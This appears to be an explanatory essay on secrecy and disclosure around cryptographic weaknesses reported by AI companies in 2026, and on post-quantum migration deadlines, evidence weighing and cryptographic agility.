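A company can sometimes prove that it has a secret result by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green one that look identical to him. He shows them to a friend, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A friend who sees the colours can always tell him whether he swapped them, while someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. After enough rounds, the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

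Google did something similar in March 2026, when it published an estimate of the resources its quantum attack on elliptic curves would need but withheld the circuit. Gidney had found the main improvement about a year earlier and wanted to publish it, as he had with earlier ones. This time, others objected that if a code-breaking machine might exist within years, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not be able to replace their old systems in time, so the details could help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish a zero-knowledge proof, which let defenders check the estimate without revealing the circuit to attackers.

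The secret lasted two months. Multiplication is the most expensive step in the circuit, and Gidney's team had already published a way to do it with fewer qubits, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. André Schrottenloher, in Rennes, combined the two papers and posted circuits with similar costs and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Keegan Ryan found bugs in the proof's public code that would have let it accept circuits that didn't work. Google has fixed the bugs, but they show that someone must check the proof system too.

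Gidney now thinks the method was a mistake, partly because his own papers gave the secret away. Announcing a hidden solution also attracts attention, and he thinks that in a field as small as quantum computing, it could easily increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals and spies can also learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details. Gidney concludes that researchers should simply publish.

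Aaronson had warned that people who estimate the resources needed to break deployed cryptography would eventually stop publishing, and that this might already have happened. Google's decision reminded him of research on nuclear fission. Physicists published freely on fission in 1939, but when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 how little uranium-235 a bomb might need, they reported the result to the British government instead of publishing it.

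That silence had mixed results. American physicists withheld measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor, and German physicists went on believing that it wouldn't. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He took this as a sign of a bomb project and wrote to Stalin. Anyone watching quantum computing has to interpret silence too. If published estimates stop falling, progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped reporting it.

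### The announcements of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of classified and military networks to accelerate their migration immediately. In a second statement that day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies' current assessment, made in consultation with the companies, was that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

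The wording rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Deutscher (2026), in *NSA urges faster post-quantum cryptography rollouts amid AI advances*, drops both qualifications by paraphrasing it as meaning that the discoveries posed no threat to encryption systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes official wording from the same day that describes the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat".

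In its guidance, the NSA also tells operators to find and remove several widely used algorithms. Matishak and Martin point out that none of these is approved for national security systems anyway, and that the agency doesn't say anyone has broken or weakened them. Readers can therefore learn little about the discoveries from the list alone.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by calling for "urgent action" in line with its own timelines. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, directed this call mainly at organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology, and recommended a "measured approach" for most others. *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*, from the IT firm KBY Technologies, notes that the tone changed but the target date for the most urgent work remained January 1, 2031. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum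 Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an Australian agency also urged faster adoption.

Eight companies supported the US government's call the same day. Paoletto lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. (In *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, Eddy (2026) counts nine.)

Some reports confused these discoveries with Anthropic's lattice papers, which had appeared two days earlier. Otto presented the NSA's push as a response to the papers, while Matishak and Martin said the connection was unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said the discoveries are unrelated to the papers. The NCSC had already said that the published research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography and advised organisations to keep to their existing timelines (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says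 NCSC*).

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest account on December 5, when they announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot fix them. The two companies reported them to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

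The public therefore doesn't know which systems the findings affect, how much computation an attack would need, or whether the two companies found the same thing. It also doesn't know whether anyone else found the weaknesses first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers this last question crucial because the NSA employs many mathematicians and publishes little of what they discover.

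### Weighing a witness

Every speaker in this case stands to gain or lose from how people react, and most depend on the same few sources.

| Speaker | How they know | Reasons to exaggerate | Reasons to play it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | the companies told it | wants suppliers to migrate faster | fear of panic; may want to use the weakness itself |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | they found the weaknesses | shows how capable their models are | fear of blame and of new restrictions |
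| Cloudflare | its chief executive says it was briefed | already offers post-quantum encryption | would alarm its own customers |
| NCSC | not stated | wants organisations to meet its 2031 date | fear of rushed, badly tested changes |

A warning is weaker evidence if the speaker would have given it anyway. The NSA had wanted a faster migration for years, and its new purchasing rules take effect on January 1, 2027, so it might have used even a minor discovery to press its suppliers. But Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning is "quite rare".

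Suppose a planner starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the findings will let a well-funded attacker break real keys within five years. The planner also thinks the NSA would be 80% likely to issue this warning if that were true and 40% likely if it weren't. The warning then doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a 33% chance. The increase depends on how readily the planner thinks the NSA would warn about a minor finding. If that likelihood were 10% instead of 40%, the odds would rise eightfold to 8 to 4, a 67% chance.

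More witnesses help only if they have separate knowledge. If a second witness also doubles the odds, the planner's 33% becomes 50%, but a witness who simply trusts the first adds nothing. Several of the eight companies may have signed without seeing any evidence. The British, American and Australian agencies share intelligence closely, so their judgments may not be independent either. NIST would be a valuable second opinion, because it sets the civilian standards and codebreaking isn't its job. But Soghoian notes that NIST's statement of December 3 seems to concern only the published lattice research.

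How the speakers spend their own money is better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is expensive and disruptive, though it also fits the advice they are helping the government to spread. It does make it more believable that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, as they claim. If they were lying, they would be moving their own secrets onto cryptography they knew to be weak.

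The same test applies to reassurances. Officials might deny an immediate and widespread threat whether or not they knew of a serious weakness, because a government that knew of one would still have reason to avoid causing panic. The experts who told Geller they had seen no evidence that AI had cracked encryption were probably right about what they had seen, but they would also have seen no evidence if the companies had found something serious and kept it secret.

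### The case for withholding

When researchers find a bug in a browser, they normally tell its maker privately and publish after the maker has had time to fix it, often 90 days. But a mathematical weakness in widely used cryptography takes years to remove, and some old equipment can never be updated. Publishing the method early would let every capable attacker use it while most targets were still vulnerable. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that the government was right to treat "who sees what when" as its own decision, as Reuters reports in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

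Keeping a weakness secret helps only until someone else finds it. If the chance of that is 3% each month, the secret has a 69% chance of lasting a year but only a 16% chance of lasting through a five-year migration. At 10% a month, those chances fall to 28% and almost zero. Secrecy may therefore protect organisations that can move within months, such as browser makers and cloud providers, but do little for a hospital whose equipment takes years to replace.

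Events in 2026 suggest that the chance of someone else finding a secret result in any given month isn't small. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and Schrottenloher needed only two months to match Google's circuit. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that China's AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. Still, even a few months could matter a great deal if the largest services used the time well.

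### The case against

The December announcements seem to have already given up much of the benefit of secrecy. By announcing that weaknesses exist and that AI models found them, the companies and the government drew attention to the problem and revealed that it has a solution, which are two of the effects Gidney described. They also named two of the companies that hold the details. They withheld the method from attackers, but this secrecy also leaves defenders without the names of the systems to fix first.

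If an organisation has two old systems, only one of which has the weakness, and money to replace one this year, it would choose correctly half the time with no other information. Publishing the name of the affected system and roughly what resources an attack would need would let it choose correctly every time, without revealing how the attack works. Google did this for its quantum circuit. The name would also direct rival researchers to the right problem, but it would help a defender more than another call to hurry.

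Vague warnings can also do harm. Reuters reports that the price of bitcoin fell dramatically after the December 2 announcement. Soghoian fears a rushed version of the computer upgrades before the year 2000, without the years of planning and testing. Such a migration could itself take down important systems. He cites Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, who thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and calls the migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

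Restricting research is harder to defend than withholding one method. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

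Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One of the sources added that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. An agency that reads foreign communications would see the findings first, and it could benefit from any delay before the rest of the world learned of a weakness.

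Secrecy also weakens the evidence for every scheme that nobody has publicly broken, because a lack of published attacks is reassuring only if people publish what they find. If half of all discoveries stay secret, a search with an 80% chance of finding an existing attack has only a 40% chance of producing a public break. For a scheme that started with a 20% risk of being breakable, the absence of a public break then lowers the risk to only 13%, rather than 5%. The evidence also stops improving if the companies stop searching.

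A company can partly fix this by saying publicly that it has found no weakness in a particular scheme, as Anthropic did for classical attacks on lattices. But if companies are allowed to publish only good news, people will soon take silence as a sign that a company has found a weakness, which is what the restriction was meant to hide.

### Letting outsiders check

Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them talk about the findings, with NIST instead of the NSA speaking for the government. As he understands it, the experts who know them now are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

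CIRG's review of the lattice papers, in which it formed its own view of the attack, is a partial model for handling secret findings. Reviewers could examine a secret finding and report whether it is correct, which systems it affects and roughly what resources an attack would need, without publishing the method. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would not be selling a product, breaking codes or judging their own discovery.

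Until someone publishes such a review, an organisation can sort its options by how much each depends on what the secret findings are. Listing its old cryptography and turning on hybrid key exchange are worthwhile even if the findings are minor. Replacing every signature key within weeks makes sense only if the findings are serious, close to practical and relevant to those keys, and no official has publicly claimed all three. A ministry with secrets that a foreign government wants might reasonably act on a one-in-three chance. A shop that rushed and broke its own payment system would probably do itself more harm than the weakness would.

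## Setting deadlines and keeping the ability to change again

A hospital that expects a code-breaking quantum computer in 2045 can't migrate until its software supplier offers ML-KEM, and the supplier has little reason to add it until customers ask for it. A common deadline lets both work towards the same year without agreeing on when the machine will arrive. It also gives managers a date to budget for, which they wouldn't get from a probability estimate.

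The drawback is that whoever picks the date also decides how much risk everyone will accept, usually without saying so. A shop's order records and a spy agency's files can't sensibly have the same deadline. Governments have therefore set different dates for different systems, but news reports often treat them as a single date.

### What the American rules require

The 2035 target comes from a 2022 US national security memorandum, which aimed to remove "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible" by then. NIST built its draft transition plan around that year. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) note in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to get from a standard into full use. The first post-quantum standards came out in August 2024, so at that pace they would reach full use between 2034 and 2044. Meeting the target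 would therefore require a migration near the fast end of past experience.

The draft's 2030 date comes instead from NIST's earlier plan to ban public-key schemes with only 112 bits of security, such as RSA-2048, from January 1, 2031. The draft now deprecates these schemes after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, so that organisations can move straight to post-quantum schemes. Organisations may still use a deprecated scheme but must weigh the risk. A copy of the draft's signature table from NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry, shows that stronger versions of RSA and ECC go straight from acceptable to disallowed in 2035.

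In a forum thread about the draft (Moody, 2024, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*), Mike Gardiner called that jump odd and suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033. The December 2026 news strengthens his case. If the rumour about 256-bit curves is right, they are now weaker than RSA-2048, but the draft would phase out RSA-2048 first. In March 2026, NIST's Regenscheid (2026) still presented the draft's dates as proposals.

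The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (Executive Order 14412, 2026) sets earlier deadlines only for government systems that are officially designated as high-value assets or whose failure could have a high impact. These systems must use post-quantum key exchange by December 31, 2030, and post-quantum signatures by December 31, 2031. The order's stated reason is that adversaries may be collecting American data now to decrypt later. The order sets no date for agencies' ordinary systems, although Otto describes it as moving the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030.

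Part of the confusion may come from the instructions that followed two days later. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-26-15), Vought (2026) told agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030. The wording is almost the same as in 2022, but the deadline is five years earlier. The memorandum's schedule for the remaining systems still runs to 2035, and even then allows for risk and for what suppliers can offer. Vought justifies the hurry by noting that a code-breaking machine may arrive in the coming decade.

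| Date | What is due | Who must do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases use post-quantum schemes | National security systems |
| January 2, 2030 | Support for TLS 1.3, which hybrid key exchange needs | Civilian agencies |
| December 31, 2030 | Post-quantum key exchange | Civilian agencies' priority systems |
| December 31, 2030 | Compliance with NIST's standards, under a rule still to come | Covered federal contractors |
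| 2031 | Post-quantum schemes throughout | National security systems |
| December 31, 2031 | Post-quantum signatures | Civilian agencies' priority systems |
| 2035 | Remaining systems | Civilian agencies |

The order tells regulators to propose a rule requiring contractors to meet all applicable post-quantum standards by the end of 2030, with no extra year for signatures. Depending on how regulators define "applicable", some contractors may have to replace their signatures a year before the agencies they work for.

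National security systems follow the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules instead, which start with purchasing. According to Stern (2026), new purchases must be quantum-resistant from 2027, all equipment must be capable of quantum resistance by 2030, and all systems must be quantum-resistant by 2031. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) gives top priority to signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, because the method for checking them often stays fixed for the life of the system. Owners can apply for waivers for equipment already in use. The Department of War similarly requires its systems to support post-quantum schemes by the end of 2030 or be phased out, and to use them by the end of 2031, with some exceptions.

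Britain's NCSC wants organisations to finish their inventories and plans by 2028, their most urgent changes by 2031 and everything else by 2035. Under the European Union's 2025 roadmap, member states should start by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and medium-risk uses by the end of 2035. Google's 2029 target is earlier than either deadline for the most urgent changes, and Otto reports that the company cited similar concerns. Google has an easier job than a government in one respect, because it controls both a major browser and many of the servers the browser connects to.

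### The risk that a date implies

Neither the executive order nor the memorandum states how likely a code-breaking machine is to exist by its deadlines. In *GAUGE*, Gupta and Rana (2026) work out the risk implied by NIST's deadline. They take 2035, add three years for the migration and the number of years the data must stay secret, then look up the chance that a machine arrives by the resulting year.

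For data that must stay secret for 5 years, the sum is 2043 and the chance of exposure is about 18%. For data that must stay secret for 30 years, the sum is 2068 and the chance is about 83%. Keeping the 30-year data to the same 18% would have required a deadline of 2010, long before any of the new standards existed. Gupta and Rana conclude that a 2035 deadline is defensible for short-lived data but too late for long-lived data.

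Adding three years to the deadline is debatable. It fits an organisation that starts its migration when the deadline arrives, or finishes three years late. If everyone stopped using the old schemes by 2035, the last exposed message would date from that year, and the sums would be 2040 and 2065.

The assumed arrival dates matter much more. Gupta and Rana took theirs from the Global Risk Institute's survey, citing the 2019 edition "with later updates", and give only the two points above. Shaw's curves, which use the 2025 edition, put the machine's arrival much earlier. Those curves give a 64–79% chance for the 5-year data and over 99% for the 30-year data, counting from the start of 2026 and assuming the same three-year delay, with old schemes in use until the end of 2035.

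Gupta and Rana are right that a single date can't protect both kinds of data equally, whichever curve one uses. But their view that 2035 is acceptable for short-lived data depends on the 18% figure, and few planners would accept 64%. If the machine couldn't arrive before 2050, the 5-year data would be entirely safe, but the 30-year data would still be at risk.

Shaw's curves can also be used to compare the official dates, assuming that everyone meets them. Each range gives the chance that a code-breaking machine exists by the time in question:

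| Old schemes in use until the end of | By that date | Before 5-year data expires | Before 30-year data expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | 6–17% | 24–44% | 97–98% |
| 2030 | 8–22% | 28–49% | 97–98% |
| 2031 | 12–28% | 33–54% | 98–99% |
| 2035 | 28–49% | 51–70% | 99% |

For signatures, all that matters is the chance that the old cryptography can be broken by the deadline, and moving the deadline from 2035 to 2031 cuts that chance roughly in half. For data that must stay secret for 30 years, an earlier deadline barely changes the chance that the last message sent with the old encryption becomes readable within its 30 years. An earlier deadline still helps, because each year gained protects another year's messages. None of these figures measures the chance that someone actually reads the data.

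The curves are also based on the assumption that only a quantum computer can break the old schemes. If the weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 let someone attack elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) with ordinary computers, all the percentages for ECC are too low.

### SHA-1's twenty-five-year exit

Deadlines for replacing cryptography have slipped badly before. SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, which a signer usually signs instead of the file. An attacker who can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the harmful one. Finding such a pair should have taken about 2^80 operations.

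In 2005 researchers showed that finding a collision in the hash function SHA-1 would take fewer operations than expected. According to *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), NIST urged federal agencies in 2006 to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. It now recommends completing the move away from SHA-1 by the end of 2030, twenty years after that first deadline.

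SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, had existed since about 2001, so the delay was not caused by the lack of a replacement. Gupta and Rana report that researchers produced the first real collision for full SHA-1 in 2017, using about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-chip time. SHA-1 was still in use in some places by then, despite twelve years of warning.

Compatibility was the main obstacle. A website that drops an old algorithm may cut off visitors whose software supports nothing newer, so its administrator is tempted to wait. Certification authorities' own certificates can last for decades, and a program that stops accepting the algorithm used in one of them also rejects every certificate that depends on that certificate. Encryption had the same problem. AES became a standard in 2001, but NIST didn't disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024.

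The 25 years for SHA-1 run until NIST wants its final uses gone, so they show how long the last few systems can take, rather than a typical system. If the post-quantum migration took as long from the first standards, it would end in 2049. Organisations now have more warning, and many programs update themselves. But organisations have to replace every kind of public-key algorithm at once, and the new ones take up much more space. A SHA-256 fingerprint is only 12 bytes longer than a SHA-1 fingerprint, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,356 bytes longer than an elliptic-curve one.

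### Building systems that can change again

Barker and colleagues expect more migrations after this one. They recommend cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another while keeping the system secure and running. This starts with an inventory, because an organization can't replace an algorithm it doesn't know it is using. Executive Order 14412 helps with this by requiring officials to publish, by March 2027, the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the cryptography inside a product.

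The next requirement is that cryptographic algorithms be easy to replace. An email program, for example, shouldn't contain its own code for elliptic-curve signatures. It should call a separate library to sign the message, and an administrator should be able to change which algorithm the library uses. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to keep that choice in a configuration file, so they can change it without a new version of the program.

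This works only if the rest of the program doesn't depend on a particular algorithm. A program that reserves 64 bytes for a signature will fail when the setting is changed to ML-DSA, whose signatures take at least 2,420 bytes. Barker and colleagues therefore want designers to allow for keys and signatures of very different sizes. For an old system that nobody can safely modify, they suggest a gateway, a separate device that handles the cryptography for it.

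An organisation also has to test the replacement. At the more advanced stages of the maturity scale that Barker and colleagues propose, teams regularly practise changing algorithms and measure the effect on their work. For example, a company could switch a test network from the lattice-based ML-DSA to the hash-based SLH-DSA for a day. Programs with a hidden size limit would quickly fail on the much larger signatures, so the company would find them before an attack on lattices forced it to switch.

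### Where agility fails

The ability to change algorithms can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. A company that had relied on SIKE alone in July 2022 and replaced it the day after the attack appeared would have protected only its new messages.

Agility is more valuable for signatures, because a company that replaces its keys before anyone forges a signature loses nothing. But the company still has to know about the break to replace them in time.

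The defender also needs a replacement algorithm. According to its FAQ, the NSA approves only ML-KEM-1024 for key exchange in national security systems and doesn't currently plan to add future NIST standards, because more algorithms make it harder for systems to work together. If an attack defeated structured lattices, those systems might have no approved post-quantum scheme to switch to, even if they could switch within hours. HQC would fill that gap for other users once NIST finishes standardizing it.

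Supporting several algorithms also creates a weakness. When two computers connect, one sends a list of the schemes it supports and the other picks from it. In a downgrade attack, someone in the middle deletes the post-quantum schemes from the list. The list then looks like one from an out-of-date computer, so the receiving computer picks an old scheme that the attacker can break. To prevent this, the two computers check that the list received matches the list sent. But the check gives no protection if it depends on a signature the attacker can forge, so Barker and colleagues want the check to be at least as strong as any scheme the two computers might choose.

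Agility therefore has drawbacks, because each additional option needs testing and gives attackers more code to examine. Barker and colleagues recommend removing algorithms once they are disallowed, and periodically removing those that nobody uses. This advice partly supports the NSA's short list. A reasonable compromise is one default algorithm and one tested backup from a different mathematical family, with everything else switched off.

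Some hardware, such as a chip that checks updates with a fixed algorithm, can't change. For these devices, Barker and colleagues suggest choosing the most conservative version of each algorithm at the start, based on how long the device will last. Vought's memorandum prioritizes replacing or retiring systems that can't support post-quantum or hybrid schemes, which is expensive but avoids relying on updates that won't arrive.

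### How far the migration has got

Post-quantum key exchange is much more widely deployed than post-quantum signatures. The share of Cloudflare's human traffic that uses post-quantum encryption rose from just over half in October 2025 to 73% in the figure Latacora cited in December 2026. A few browser makers and network companies brought about most of this increase by turning on hybrid key exchange in routine updates, so most users didn't have to decide anything.

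The 73% covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. The connection from Cloudflare to the website's own server may still use X25519 alone, as may a company's internal network. The figure is also a share of traffic rather than systems, so a hospital scanner that sends one report a day barely affects it, even though the report may need protection for decades.

No comparable progress is visible for signatures. The security firm Artemis found no post-quantum certificates among its customers. Those customers aren't a representative sample, but the result would be unlikely if many organisations had switched. A website can't switch by itself, because it needs a certification authority to issue the new certificate and browsers to accept it.

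### When a migration is finished

An organisation can formally meet a deadline while much of its data is still exposed, because a server that supports ML-KEM will still use X25519 alone with an older browser. The migration of key exchange is complete only when the server refuses any connection that relies entirely on an old scheme. It can still accept hybrids, since the old scheme is no longer their only protection. The organisation can check its readiness by switching off the old schemes for an hour, then for a day, and seeing what stops working.

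For signatures, replacing one's own certificates isn't enough. As long as browsers accept certificates signed with RSA, an attacker who breaks a certification authority's RSA key can forge a certificate for a bank that switched to ML-DSA years ago. The bank's customers are safe from this attack only when their browsers reject RSA certificates, and that depends on browser makers and certification authorities finishing their own work.

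Stored data needs separate treatment. NIST's "legacy use" category allows an old algorithm to decrypt existing files or check existing signatures, but not to protect anything new. Vought tells agencies to find sensitive long-lived data and re-encrypt it under keys protected by post-quantum schemes. Old signatures are harder to handle. Once anyone can forge RSA signatures, the signature on a 2020 contract will be weak evidence in 2040 unless the contract's owner has added a post-quantum signature or other trustworthy evidence that the contract existed before the break.

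The inventory should then show no old scheme used as the only protection, apart from exceptions with a named owner and a replacement date. Automated scans can confirm much of this, though they may miss equipment that is rarely connected. The last test is to replace one of the new algorithms in a realistic trial and measure the time from the decision until the last machine is changed. This gives the organisation a measured value of y, the years a migration takes, for planning its next one.
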